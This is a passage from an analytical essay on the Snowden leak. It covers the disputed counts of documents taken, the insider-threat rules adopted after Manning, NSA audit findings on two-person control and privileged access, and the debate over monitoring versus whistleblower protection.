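It is less clear what the figure measures. A download script can request a page and receive an error. It may list a file's name and location without copying the file, or copy it to a network drive from which the user later deletes it. Even a file the user kept may never have left the network. The total depends on which of these stages is counted, and the earlier stages are the easiest to count because servers tend to record requests.

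In an interview after he retired, Alexander doubted that anybody knew what Snowden had actually taken, because "we don't have an accurate way of counting". He said the agency could accurately count only the documents Snowden had touched and might have downloaded, which numbered more than a million. The Intercept's *Keith Alexander Unplugged* (2014) quotes the exchange. Its author, Glenn Greenwald, was one of the journalists who received Snowden's files.

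Clapper went further in June 2014. "We think that a lot of what he looked at, he couldn't pull down," he told the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, whose article appeared as Lawrence Journal-World's *Snowden's impact being reassessed*. A senior intelligence official told Ignatius that the government had lowered an earlier estimate of 1.77 million documents. Over three years, the official descriptions changed as follows:

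| Date | Who gave the figure | Documents | What Snowden had done with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Officials, in Dawn | Tens of thousands | Downloaded |
| February 2014 | Officials, in The Durango Herald | About 1.7 million | Gained access to |
| May 2014 | Alexander, in The Intercept | More than a million | Touched, and may have downloaded |
| June 2014 | A senior official, in Lawrence Journal-World | About 1.5 million, plus some 200,000 believed to be with the media | Probably downloaded the 1.5 million |
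| September 2016 | House Intelligence Committee | About 1.5 million | Removed |

From 2014 on, the numbers stay within a fairly narrow range, but the verb changes from "touched" to "removed". Nobody has publicly explained how a count of documents that Snowden probably downloaded became a count of documents that he took out of the building. Investigators may have found new evidence of removal between 2014 and 2016 that remains classified.

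His defenders think no such evidence exists. The journalist Charlie Savage wrote that investigators had determined only that Snowden "touched" about 1.5 million files, essentially those that his search program had indexed. Marcy Wheeler's Emptywheel post *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017) quotes Savage and adds an argument based on one of the committee's footnotes. The 1.5 million leaves out 374,000 blank documents that Snowden downloaded from an Army message system. Including them would bring the total to almost 1.9 million, a fifth of them blank. Wheeler takes the blank documents as proof that Snowden downloaded things he did not intend to leak, since nobody would choose to leak a blank document.

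This is a good argument about his intentions but a weaker one about removal, since someone who gathers files without looking at them may also carry them out without looking. The committee itself thinks that even Snowden probably does not know the full contents of what he took. Wheeler also contends that the figure came from the Defense Intelligence Agency at a time when members of Congress wanted damaging material about Snowden and more money for the Pentagon to deal with the leak. That may well have made the agency less cautious. But an agency looking for the largest possible number would presumably have counted the blank documents, and Wheeler's explanation that it left them out because counting them would have looked ridiculous is only a guess.

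The best way to settle the matter would be to examine the drives Snowden carried to Hong Kong, as Army examiners did with Manning's laptop. According to Savage, Snowden says he gave certain archives to the journalists there, destroyed his hard drives and took no files to Russia. The committee says he left encrypted drives behind (*Working Thread*). In August 2013, British authorities seized digital files from David Miranda, Greenwald's partner, as he changed planes at Heathrow, and the Associated Press linked this to the effort to find out how much the Guardian had received. Even a complete copy of the journalists' archive would show only what Snowden gave them, not what else he took and kept or destroyed.

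### The traces Snowden says he left

Snowden has claimed that the NSA could have used its own records to determine which documents he copied. He told James Bamford, who has written about the agency for decades, that he tried to leave "a trail of digital bread crumbs" for investigators to follow. Bamford published this in Wired in August 2014, and Techdirt's *Snowden Says He Purposely Left Clues For NSA* (2014) reproduces the passage. In PBS's *Snowden supporters fear Americans will lose interest*, Bamford repeated that the clues were meant to distinguish the documents Snowden had copied from those he had only seen, and to show that he was a whistleblower interested in domestic eavesdropping and not in other subjects, such as Russia or North Korea. Snowden did not tell Bamford how many documents he had copied, but said the number was considerably lower than 1.7 million.

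Snowden certainly made the claim, but it is unclear whether the traces existed. Neither account describes what they consisted of, and the published text of the committee's review doesn't mention any. Two months earlier, Clapper had acknowledged that Snowden took less than officials first thought. That is consistent with the claim, but Clapper attributed the difference to files that Snowden had failed to download. Even if the NSA had found the traces, it could not have relied on them to set an upper limit on what Snowden took, because he could have left some of the documents he copied unmarked. Investigators would have needed independent records to check.

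The committee did not ask him about any of this. To avoid disturbing a future prosecution, it did not interview anyone the Justice Department had identified as a possible trial witness, including Snowden. The reason is understandable, but the decision left the committee with only one side's explanation of ambiguous records. Wheeler points to other places where the committee relied on the NSA when a better source was available. For example, it quoted an NSA security official on why Snowden left the Army, although his Army record reportedly supports Snowden's version. This damages the review's credibility on his character more than on wget or the workstation, where he and the agency disagree more about his reasons than his actions.

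### Three tiers of documents

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which assessed the damage for the intelligence agencies, had to decide how to treat documents that might not have left the building. It sorted the documents into three tiers. The first contains documents that have appeared in the media in whole or in part. The second contains unpublished documents that, based on the forensic evidence, Snowden "would have collected in the course of collecting" the first tier. The intelligence agencies believe that journalists have these. The government has withheld most of its description of the third tier, but Wheeler understands it to contain documents that Snowden accessed in some other way.

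In June 2014, Ignatius's official put the first tier at about 300 documents, the second at about 200,000 and the third at about 1.5 million. That is about 1.7 million in total, with nearly nine-tenths in the third tier. The committee gives 1.5 million as the total for all three tiers, so the two accounts differ on what that figure covers. Either way, most of the documents attributed to Snowden are in the third tier, where the evidence that he passed them to anyone is weakest.

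The second tier is also an inference, though a more reasonable one. Suppose Snowden's script ran from page 1 to page 500 of a numbered series, and a newspaper later printed a document from page 212. Investigators would assume he had the other 499 pages. To make such inferences, they needed to know what the servers had held at the time. Officials told Ignatius that they had pieced together a replica of the top-secret files as they were then. Army examiners had done something similar when they reran Manning's download script, but they could compare the results with hundreds of detainee files on WikiLeaks, whereas in 2014 the NSA had about 300 published documents to check against its whole reconstruction.

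By late May 2016, the intelligence agencies had no plans to assess the damage from the second and third tiers, and the committee complained that this left their account of the harm incomplete. The Defense Department, by contrast, had reviewed all 1.5 million documents. Wheeler infers that the intelligence agencies had watched for years for signs that the unpublished files were circulating and had found none. Or they may have decided that it wasn't worth the money to study more than a million documents that Snowden might never have taken.

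## The controls adopted afterwards, and what inspectors found

The US government wrote its basic rules on insider threats after Manning's leak, and they had barely taken effect when Snowden left Hawaii. The NSA then started its own programme, which included a two-person rule for certain actions. Inspectors from the Defense Department and the NSA later checked how much of the programme the agency had carried out.

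### The rules after Manning

Manning had taken files out on compact discs, and the Defense Department soon restricted the copying of files from SIPRNET computers to removable media, with exceptions for people whose work required it. Rules for the whole government came later, in Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed on 7 October 2011, about sixteen months after Manning's arrest.

The order, reprinted in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, applies to every agency that operates or uses a classified network. Each agency had to put a senior official in charge of sharing and protecting classified information, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and report every year on its own compliance. The order also created the interagency National Insider Threat Task Force to write minimum standards and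 check independently whether agencies met them.

The order begins by calling for agencies to share classified information immediately with authorised users, and it does not tell them to let fewer people read it. Manning had been an authorised user of the State Department's cables. The order also forbids insider threat programmes from trying to deter lawful whistleblowing, which under the statutes it names generally means going to an inspector general or to Congress, not to the press.

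The order made the Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA jointly responsible for setting technical standards to protect classified networks and for assessing whether other agencies followed them. The NSA's director held this responsibility in 2012 and 2013, while Snowden was copying the agency's files.

The task force had a year to issue its minimum standards. The White House sent them out on 21 November 2012, about six weeks late. According to the House committee, Snowden had begun his mass downloads four months before they went out. Agencies had 180 days to establish a programme. Counting from 21 November, the deadline was 20 May 2013, the day after Snowden flew to Hong Kong.

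The standards address several weaknesses that the Manning case had exposed. Each agency must be able to monitor user activity on all its classified networks. If one agency provides a network to another, the two must agree on how the provider will look for suspicious behaviour and report it. Security offices must give insider threat staff building-entry records, print logs and records of unauthorised use of removable media, and human resources offices must give them personnel files. With those files, staff who notice heavy downloading can check whether the user's job explains it. The State Department could not have done this for Manning without the Army's help.

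Employees must also sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor them and use the results against them, and a banner on each network repeats the warning. Most of the other requirements are about reviewing records and responding to what they show. Neither the order nor the standards limit how much a user may copy or require a second person to approve any action.

A more exact definition of monitoring came from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computers. It issued Directive 504 on 4 February 2014, eight months after the first articles based on Snowden's documents. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) quotes the directive's definition of user activity monitoring, which covers what an individual does "at any time, on any device" with access to government information. The software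 has to offer five capabilities:

- recording keystrokes
- capturing the full content of applications, including email, chat and any data that the user imports or exports
- capturing images of the screen
- "file shadowing", which means following a document even if the user renames or moves it
- raising an alert when a user's actions match a trigger that analysts have set

The guide warns agencies that ordinary audit logs, even thorough ones, are not an adequate substitute for the required monitoring. Software that met the directive would have helped Manning's investigators by capturing the files she exported to disc. The guide also extends monitoring to stand-alone computers, so disconnecting a machine from the network should not prevent it from being monitored.

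Agencies were slow to meet the standards. The order depended on funding from Congress, and the guide advises agencies that can't afford everything to use a risk assessment to choose which standards to fund. It also acknowledges that monitoring software is difficult to install on some networks, especially those for tightly restricted projects known as special access programmes. Some agencies have added local auditing there to make up for the gaps. In 2018 the task force developed a more advanced framework for insider threat programmes. One of the questions in its published questions and answers was why it was doing this while "many" agencies were still working towards the minimum standards (National Counterintelligence and Security Center).

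### Secure the Net

The NSA began its Secure the Net campaign in June 2013, the month Snowden's disclosures started. The campaign came to include 40 initiatives to tighten controls on computer systems and data and increase oversight of staff. Much of the public information about it comes from an audit (DODIG-2016-129) that the Department of Defense Inspector General completed in August 2016 and the government later released with heavy redactions.

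Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reports that Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, introduced a "two-person access" system after the leak. It describes the general idea as preventing any employee or contractor from reaching sensitive information unless another employee approves. The two-person initiative that the auditors examined was narrower and covered entry to data centres and machine rooms. For system administrators, they examined a different control, two-stage authentication, which requires administrators to prove their identity in at least two separate ways. That makes it harder to use someone else's account, but an administrator can still act alone. One of the redacted initiatives may have applied the two-person rule that Congress had ordered for administrators.

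### What a second person can prevent

At a data centre, two-person control begins with a list of people allowed inside. The door opens only after two people on the list have identified themselves, and the lock or a guard records both names. The two then stay in sight of each other until they leave. The servers sit in locked racks, and somebody keeps track of the keys. These controls make it hard for a lone insider to pull out a drive or plug a device into a server. They don't stop someone from copying files over the network from a desk, which is how both Manning and Snowden gathered theirs.

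For system administration, the second person has to approve a command. An administrator who wants to open a colleague's private drive, for example, submits the command with a reason. The system holds it until another administrator reads and approves it from a separate account, then runs that command and logs both names. An administrator acting alone could no longer use administrative privileges to read other people's files or turn off logging unnoticed.

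This control covers only the commands on its list. Much of what Snowden collected with wget came from internal web pages, and fetching a page is too routine for any agency to require approval each time. The rule might have stopped him from searching colleagues' drives, if that required an administrator's powers, but it probably wouldn't have stopped his scripts.

Removable media are a better place to intervene, because both leakers needed them to get data out of the building. The agency disables disc burners and USB ports on ordinary computers. An employee who needs to take files off the network sends a data transfer agent a request naming the files, the destination and the reason. The agent checks the request and writes the files to a disc on a designated machine, which keeps a record. Under this system, Manning would have had to give an agent a reason for copying 250,000 State Department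 cables to a disc.

This amounts to two-person control only if data transfer agents can't approve their own requests. Otherwise, an agent can remove data alone. The audit distinguishes between general agents, whose main job is moving data, and privileged agents, who use removable media for administrative work. It also notes that one user can hold both privileged access and general transfer authority. Such a person could gather files from across the network and carry them out, as Snowden did.

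### The 2016 audit

Congress ordered the audit to find out whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden exploited and had finished Secure the Net. The agency's director had wanted all 40 initiatives complete by June 2015. That month, the NSA told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

The Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven privileged-access initiatives that its auditors considered higher risk. Between January and July 2016, the auditors visited NSA headquarters, the agency's Texas centre, its Utah data centre and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not visit Hawaii, where Snowden had worked. They did not choose the sites or initiatives at random, so their results are weak evidence about the other 33 initiatives.

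| Initiative | Auditors' judgement | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Create a new system administration model | Effective | The model set out levels of access according to the task |
| Assess the number of system administrators | Effective | The NSA had sorted them into three tiers and removed privileges from some who did not need them |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented | No guidance on managing keys; unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
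| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented | Some high-risk administrators did not have to use it |
| Monitor privileged users' activities | Not effective | The technology did not cover all of them |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | The number rose after the NSA reset it |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effective | The number rose after the NSA reset it |

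The NSA did best at defining and classifying its administrators and worst at reducing their number and monitoring what they did, though those last two measures would have been more of an obstacle to someone in Snowden's position.

Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials told the auditors that they had tracked these users in a manual spreadsheet, which they no longer had, and they could not document the number they had reported to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in June 2013. Between July and September 2013, the agency revoked the privileges of a group of users and told them to apply by email, with a justification, to regain access. The deputy chief information officer described the removals as arbitrary but said the agency had considered each email before restoring anyone's access.

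The agency recorded this reduction in privileged users as complete in July 2013. The auditors objected that the agency had only counted its privileged users and should then have begun reducing their number. Instead, the number rose consistently as people enrolled again, through May 2016, the end of the period the auditors tracked.

The NSA also kept its only list of data transfer agents by hand, and that list had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In June 2013 the agency therefore had no reliable record of who was allowed to take data off its networks. In January 2014 it required everyone who wanted this authority to apply for it. By March it had received fewer applications than its estimate of the earlier number of agents, and on that basis it declared the initiative complete, though officials admitted they could not substantiate the estimate. The number of approved agents grew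 over the following year.

The deputy chief information officer replied that the real purpose had been to overhaul how the agency vetted these agents, not to reduce their number. That is reasonable, since a larger group of properly vetted agents might be safer than a smaller, unvetted one. But the initiative was titled as a reduction, and the agency had reported one. The government has redacted all the figures, so the growth could have been small. It is also impossible to tell whether the NSA had more privileged users and transfer agents in 2016 than when Snowden worked there, because nobody knew the original totals.

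At the data centres, the auditors found that staff followed consistent procedures when authorising people to enter. But when the auditors tried the server racks inside, they found unlocked ones in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, along with other unsecured equipment. When racks are unlocked, the control depends on the two people watching each other the whole time, because either could plug in a device while the other was at the far end of a row.

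The NSA had first introduced two-stage authentication for a group of administrators it considered its highest risk. Officials admitted that they had followed no formal process in choosing the group, and they had left out some high-risk administrators. After the audit, the NSA agreed to expand the control, but its plan still did not include all system and network administrators. It also agreed with the recommendation on automated monitoring but did not commit to monitoring everyone with privileged access.

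The auditors blamed these failures on the lack of a strategy. The NSA had chosen its initiatives in working groups that kept no record of their discussions, and had not decided in advance how to judge whether an initiative was complete. In some cases officials wrote the internal report on an initiative after they had declared it finished. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, nearly three years after the campaign began.

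### The NSA's reply

Responding for the NSA, chief information officer Gregory Smithberger accepted every recommendation but called the progress "a good news story", because the agency had improved its security in a short time while continuing its intelligence work on a complex global network. The auditors had written that the NSA was more concerned with taking action than with assessing risks and planning. Smithberger asked them to describe its approach as tactical or reactionary instead, because of the urgency after June 2013. They agreed it had been both, but thought the agency should still have had a strategy, and left their sentence unchanged.

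Urgency is a good explanation for what the NSA did in the summer of 2013, when its officials could not know whether someone else was about to do what Snowden had done, but a weaker one for what the agency told Congress two years later. The agency's own records listed at least four of the seven audited initiatives as complete, including both reductions. Officials said the director had approved more time for eight initiatives, but the documents they provided did not support this.

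Smithberger also argued that no single control could eliminate the insider threat and that the NSA relied on layers of defence. The auditors accepted that some risk would always remain. With layered defences, an insider who gets past one control may still be stopped by another. But the three initiatives that the auditors found ineffective cover successive steps of one route: gaining privileged access, using it unmonitored, and copying the data to removable media. An insider who took that route might get past several layers. Smithberger's letter may have described other safeguards that would have stopped them, but the government has redacted much of it.

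### Inspections from 2017 to 2019

The NSA followed Secure the Net with a broader campaign called Secure the Enterprise. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017) examined both, and this time the auditors sampled devices in Hawaii as well as at headquarters. The government has redacted nearly all of their findings, but some recommendations are readable.

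One recommendation is that the NSA identify every desktop computer on its network and decide how to watch those "where user activity monitoring is not being conducted". Some desktops at the agency apparently still had no monitoring four and a half years after Snowden's disclosures and nearly four years after Directive 504. The same recommendation calls for regular tests to check that the monitoring software is installed and sending reports. Another is that the agency find out how many enclaves it has and where they are. Enclaves are groups of devices separated from the rest of the network. A third recommendation calls for "immediate action" to secure one enclave, whose name is redacted.

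The auditors also reported that the NSA was doing fewer random inspections at building entrances than before. These inspections are a last chance to stop somebody leaving with a disc if earlier controls have failed. The auditors wanted continuous inspections at the highest-risk places until the agency could afford more, and asked it to identify its most sensitive enclaves and the places where data transfer agents worked.

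The inspectors asked the director to check whether the initiatives the agency had reported as complete met their goals, a problem that had also arisen in 2016. After the agency's first response, they classed eight of the ten recommendations as unresolved, meaning that the NSA had either not agreed to act or not proposed anything that would fix the problem. It had proposed adequate action on the other two. The report dates from December 2017, when the NSA still had a month to send further comments, so these figures show only its initial position.

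The NSA Office of the Inspector General published the first unclassified edition of its *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* on 25 July 2018, covering the six months to the end of March. It reported many cases where the agency had not followed its own rules for protecting networks and data. The NSA had still not properly implemented two-person access at its data centres and equipment rooms, which Nextgov considered perhaps the most striking finding. Security plans for computer systems were often inaccurate or incomplete.

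The inspector general also found that staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses. This is a different danger from the one Snowden posed, because a virus scan protects the network from what comes in on a drive but does not check what leaves. Still, the finding suggests that drives were moving on and off the network without all the required checks. *NSA Watchdog* (Ackerman, 2018) quotes an anonymous former employee who claimed in October 2017 that most operators knew how to get data from the classified networks to the internet even without USB drives. Nothing in the inspector general's published findings confirms this claim.

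A year later, the inspector general reported the same three problems. ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019) lists them among findings for October 2018 to March 2019, and Defense One (2019) also reported them. By then the NSA had been working on two-person access for more than five years. The public summaries omit how many rooms fell short and how badly, so the agency may have reduced the problem considerably without eliminating it. The findings are also several years old, so they can't show how well the NSA runs these controls today.

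### How two-person control fails

Even an agency that uses two-person control everywhere can lose the benefit if the second person stops checking. Suppose an administrator has to review 50 requests from colleagues each working day, or about 12,500 a year. In most years, all of them will be legitimate. After months of careful checking without a single rejection, the administrator learns that checking makes no difference, while refusing or delaying a request annoys a colleague and holds up work. Eventually, the administrator approves requests without really checking them.

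The NSA's reset may illustrate the problem, although it involved approving people rather than individual acts. The redacted audit doesn't show the thousands of individual decisions, but the auditors did see the total rise as users asked for their privileges back. Many of the requests were no doubt justified, since administrators can't work without privileges. But an approver who has no target to meet and only the applicant's explanation to go on will find it hard to refuse. The auditors recommended procedures to make approvers use a consistent process based on what the mission required.

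Careful approvers can also miss something if they have too little information. A request to "back up the shared drive" looks routine, and so would the command that carries it out. To judge it, the approver would need to know which files were on the drive, where the copy was going and whether anyone had asked for a backup. In 2012 a fellow administrator questioned Snowden and accepted a similar explanation. A formal approval step would have had much the same sort of person decide the same question.

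Shared credentials cause a different failure, because the system counts accounts, not people. Someone who controls a colleague's account can make a request from one account and approve it from the other, and the log will show that two people took part. Two-stage authentication would not necessarily have kept Snowden out of his colleague's account, since the certificate and password he used can count as two proofs of identity. A physical token is harder to borrow unnoticed, but its owner may still lend it to a trusted colleague. An AI company that required two approvals to copy model weights would have to make sure the approvals came from two different people.

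Two authorised people can also conspire, and no access rule can prevent that. But an insider would have to find a partner, and the person they approach may report them. Neither leak appears to have involved a knowing accomplice on the inside. Most insiders would find it easier and safer to exploit a colleague's trust than to recruit a conspirator.

Exemptions are perhaps the most common weakness, because there are usually good reasons for them. If a server fails at 3 a.m. and only one administrator is on duty, the agency has to either wait for a second or let the first work alone. Most organisations allow emergency access, which is safe only if somebody reviews each use afterwards. Other exemptions are less deliberate, as when the NSA left some administrators out of two-stage authentication without a formal way of deciding who should be included. Snowden did not need an exemption of his own,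 because the thin-on-thick workstation that let him get around the logging was ordinary equipment in Hawaii.

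## Four views of what the new controls achieve

People who know the leaks well disagree about what the controls would achieve if an agency carried out all of them, and the inspectors' findings leave the question open. Some officials expect monitoring to deter insiders or catch them early. A more modest view is that logs mostly help an agency find out afterwards what happened. The House Intelligence Committee put more weight on making files hard to copy. Whistleblower groups worry that heavy monitoring frightens employees who want to report wrongdoing lawfully.

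### Catching insiders early

The National Insider Threat Task Force argues that agencies with mature programmes can better deter and detect insiders before they do harm. Its case depends on combining records as much as on monitoring software. When the software raises an alert, analysts check other offices' records on the employee, such as travel records, disciplinary files, performance reviews and pay deductions. Facts that mean little separately may together give them reason to ask questions.

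Snowden's record contained some facts of this sort. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he received a reprimand in June 2012 for copying a senior executive into an argument about a software update, and began his mass downloads about two weeks later. In spring 2013 he also made after-hours visits to his old desk, which analysts might have noticed if they had compared building records with download logs. The reprimand is much weaker evidence, because plenty of people quarrel with managers by email and never leak anything.

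Lonny Anderson, who managed the NSA's computer networks, also wanted closer observation. On 17 June 2013 White House officials asked him whether there was another Snowden, and he said he didn't know. In a Lawfare interview that December, described in SBS's *Comment*, he explained that most of what Snowden took was open to anyone with his level of clearance, so thousands of employees could have done the same. He said the agency had seen Snowden's transfers but had "allowed him some form of anonymity". In future, Anderson said, nobody on the network would be able to do anything unobserved.

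Techdirt's *NSA Admits Lots Of People Could Have Done What Snowden Did* (2013) points out an apparent contradiction in Anderson's description of Snowden as both tracked and anonymous. The statements are compatible if he meant that the system recorded the transfers but nobody was watching them. But in that case the NSA's main problem was a lack of review, and recording more would not have solved it.

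The boldest claim for monitoring comes from William Binney, a former NSA technical director who resigned over what he saw as the agency's disregard for Americans' privacy. *NSA Implementing Fix To Prevent Snowden-Like Security Breach* (Welna, 2014) reports that Binney had developed a program to monitor every keystroke on the agency's computers. The NSA rejected it in the early 1990s because, he said, analysts didn't want "big brother" watching them. He claimed that with the program in place, "we would've picked [Snowden] out right away".

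Anderson replied that Binney's program would not have prevented the breach. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since Binney was accusing the agency of turning down a remedy twenty years earlier. But Binney did not explain how the program would have distinguished Snowden's copying from the file transfers he made for his job. Keith Alexander seems to have been closer to Binney's view. *Officials Say U.S. May Never Know Extent of Snowden’s Leaks* (Mazzetti and Schmidt, 2013) reports, from a former official who had spoken to Alexander, that the NSA was several months away from having systems that would catch the downloads when Snowden made them. Chris Inglis, Alexander's deputy, later discussed "missed signals", password sharing and siloed systems, according to the notes for Hybrid Identity Protection Podcast's *Inside the Snowden Breach with Chris Inglis* (2025).

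Agencies also have to decide which signals to look for. After the leak, the House committee favoured continuously checking cleared people's foreign travel, foreign contacts, finances and criminal records. The Federation of American Scientists, which has long followed government secrecy, objected that these checks would not have caught somebody who was neither a spy nor after money. The committee had partly recognised this problem. In a classified annex, it told the Director of National Intelligence to review whether finding potential leakers required different information from finding traditional threats.

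### Finding out afterwards

Anderson came close to a more modest view when he told Welna that there was no "silver bullet" and that a skilled, trusted insider could do damage. NIST's handbook says much the same about authorised users.

Logs are easier to use after a leak because investigators know which documents leaked. Suppose a newspaper publishes three secret documents. The logs show that 400 people opened the first, 250 opened the second and 90 opened the third, but only two opened all three. Investigators can start with those two. Before publication, nobody had a reason to compare the readers of these documents. A list of everyone with access would be far less useful, because in Snowden's case it would have contained thousands of names.

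Searching for an unknown leaker in advance is harder. Mazzetti and Schmidt put the NSA's workforce at about 35,000. If software wrongly flagged one employee in a thousand each day, analysts would have to investigate about 35 innocent people a day, and they might wait years for a real leaker.

Even this modest case for logs holds only if they are complete enough to measure the loss, and the NSA's logs in 2013 were not. Because the agency didn't know what Snowden had taken, officials sometimes first heard about a document from reporters who were preparing to publish it. The State Department then had little time to warn foreign leaders. An inventory completed a year late may still help an agency repair the damage, but it comes too late for such warnings.

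### Making files harder to remove

The House Intelligence Committee named three "relatively simple" changes that, in its judgement, would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him altogether:

- automatically detecting the malicious use of download tools such as wget
- physically disabling removable media at the workstations of staff who have no work reason to use them
- requiring two people for any transfer to removable media

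Of the new controls, only the detection of wget is monitoring. Disabling a disc drive stops a leaker even if nobody has worked out what he intends. Snowden's colleagues had not worked out his intentions, and the agency's alerts had not revealed them.

Anderson's account supports the committee's emphasis. Snowden's clearance let him read most of the documents, but Anderson said Snowden could remove them only because he was an administrator. If so, thousands of people could read the files but far fewer could remove them, and controlling removal would disrupt much less ordinary work than controlling reading. The gap between the two groups may have been smaller than Anderson implied, since NPR's *Officials* (2013) reports that some NSA computers still had usable USB ports in June 2013. Anderson said the agency had moved all of those computers into areas under two-person control by September.

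The NSA planned more than controls on removable media. Rick Ledgett, who led its investigation of the leak, spoke in December 2013 of 41 technical measures, including two-person control of "every place where someone could access data", according to Lincoln Daily News (2013). The process Anderson described the following July was narrower and still unfinished. An administrator would enter a room with one colleague, get the key to a rack from someone else, and call another person before changing the operating software. Someone planning a theft would therefore have to recruit or deceive several people.

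Binney called this "a crazy way to do it", because people, unlike software, get tired. Anderson conceded that having staff watch one another continuously would "bring the agency to its knees". That is a good reason to reserve two-person control for a few sensitive acts, such as writing to removable media, and leave the rest to software.

Logs can support these limits. The NSA was tagging sensitive documents to restrict who could open them and to let supervisors see what readers did with them. Snowden's job included moving documents to where the agency would tag them, so he handled them before they had this protection. Anderson also expected the network to lock out anyone who removed data without authorisation.

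It is less certain that an agency can keep such limits in place. Anderson said in December 2013 that the NSA had cut the number of people with privileged access by 30 per cent, but the 2016 audit found the number rising again. In *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, the security writer Bruce Schneier admitted that he had assumed the NSA "did more post-Snowden".

Access limits also work against the policy of sharing intelligence widely, which the agencies adopted after the attacks of September 2001. About 70 per cent of the NSA's staff in 2013 had joined since the attacks, according to Anderson. Joel Brenner, a former NSA inspector general, told NPR that the government had to get information quickly to people who needed it while keeping it from people who could do harm with it. He is surely right, but the NSA still had to decide who needed what. A tag can prevent an analyst from opening a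 report outside their usual subject, whereas monitoring may discourage a nervous analyst from trying.

### Frightening the wrong people

Employees who want to report wrongdoing lawfully may have more to fear from monitoring than someone like Snowden, who planned to leave the country, because they expect to keep their jobs. To prepare a complaint, they may need to search outside their usual work, collect documents and write to an inspector general or to Congress. Monitoring software could flag much of this as unusual.

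In January 2016, 22 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Freedom of the Press Foundation and the writers' group PEN American Center, asked the intelligence agencies' inspector general to find out whether insider threat programmes had targeted whistleblowers. In their letter, published as POGO's *22 Organizations Ask the IC IG to Investigate Insider Threat Program* (2016), the groups objected to a training presentation from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The presentation had classed Thomas Drake, a former NSA official whom they regard as a whistleblower, as an insider threat alongside the gunmen who attacked Fort Hood and the Washington Navy Yard. The groups also objected that nothing in Executive Order 13587 enforced its protection for lawful whistleblowers.

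Some officials seemed not to have thought the problem through. In April 2014 Senator Charles Grassley asked the FBI how its insider threat programme would protect whistleblowers. The Washington Post's *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say* reports that two FBI officials said the bureau would do so by "registering" them, declined to elaborate and walked out. The bureau may have meant a list of people its analysts should leave alone, but such a list would itself identify the whistleblowers. Jason Zuckerman, a lawyer for whistleblowers, was reminded of the McCarthy era, according to Zuckerman Law's *Washington Post Quotes Whistleblower Attorney Jason Zuckerman*.

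The complaint carries more weight coming from the Office of Special Counsel, the main federal agency responsible for protecting whistleblowers. POGO's *Insider Threat Programs Could Chill Whistleblowing, Agency Warns* describes guidance from early 2018 in which the office warned agencies that overly broad monitoring could discourage protected disclosures, including some to Congress and the media. The office added that referring whistleblowers to an insider threat programme gives the false impression that they have done something wrong. The law can protect disclosures of unclassified information to the press, though staff training may obscure this. Common Dreams found little about whistleblowing in the government's insider threat videos beyond the message that leaking to the media doesn't count as whistleblowing.

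The National Insider Threat Task Force requires lawyers and privacy officials to help design each programme so that it complies with whistleblower protections, and its guide tells agencies to look for anomalous behaviour and not to target individuals. But the guide also tells agencies to establish procedures for requesting sensitive records, including those held by inspectors general. Some programmes name a senior official to decide the request if an inspector general refuses it. An employee who knew this could reasonably doubt that a complaint would stay confidential.

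The people silenced by monitoring are hard to count, because someone who decides not to complain usually leaves no record of the decision. Individual incidents can also be ambiguous. Two whistleblowers at the Department of Veterans Affairs received an email about insider threats that many of their colleagues did not, according to Mother Jones' *Trump's VA Is Trying to Scare Off Whistleblowers During the Pandemic*. The department said it was observing Insider Threat Awareness Month, but it would not explain who was on the mailing list.

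### Lawful channels for contractors

The usual reply is that people with concerns about a secret programme can take them to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Snowden said he had raised his concerns with more than ten officials. The House Intelligence Committee found no evidence of this, but it did find an email from April 2013, after he had begun removing documents, in which he asked NSA lawyers whether executive orders had the same force as statutes.

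Snowden also argued that, as a contractor, he had no protection against retaliation. The committee disagreed, citing three sources of protection. A 1998 law let contractors take classified concerns to the intelligence committees, but it did not explicitly prohibit reprisals. A Defense Department regulation told senior leaders to ensure that nobody suffered for reporting questionable intelligence activities, and an official in the intelligence agencies' inspector general's office said the regulation would have helped to shield Snowden. Another statute protected defence contractors, mainly when they reported violations of law related to a contract. The committee thought this statute "likely" covered Snowden, but acknowledged that his objections to surveillance had nothing to do with contracts.

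On this evidence, Snowden had a lawful way to object to a surveillance programme and a regulation that supported him, but no statute plainly prohibited his employer from punishing him for doing so. POGO's *President Obama Issues Landmark Directive for National Security and Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* describes a ban on retaliation against the intelligence agencies' employees, but the committee did not cite that directive in his case. Amendments to the contractor statute that took effect in July 2013, weeks after the leak, explicitly excluded people working for intelligence agencies.

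Congress has since filled much of this gap. In January 2018 the FISA Amendments Reauthorization Act extended the ban on reprisals to employees of intelligence contractors. The ban covers lawful disclosures to recipients such as inspectors general and the intelligence committees, but does not protect someone who gives classified documents to the press. Campaigners still consider the law too weak. Spielberger (2025), in *Restoring Public Trust Through UAP Transparency and Whistleblower Protection*, urged a House task force to strengthen whistleblower protections, especially in national security.

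Protection from reprisal also does not guarantee that anyone will act on a complaint. The Federation of American Scientists argued that, before the leak, the intelligence committees had failed to understand or represent public concern about surveillance. An employee who agreed would have had little reason to expect the committees to act.

### Where the views part

These views are partly compatible, since an agency can disable its disc drives, read its logs and protect whistleblowers at the same time. They differ on whether insiders respond to the chance of being identified. The task force and the whistleblower groups both assume that monitoring changes behaviour, and disagree mainly about whose. If leakers ignore the risk while lawful complainants take it seriously, monitoring may do more harm than good as a deterrent, though it could still help investigators.

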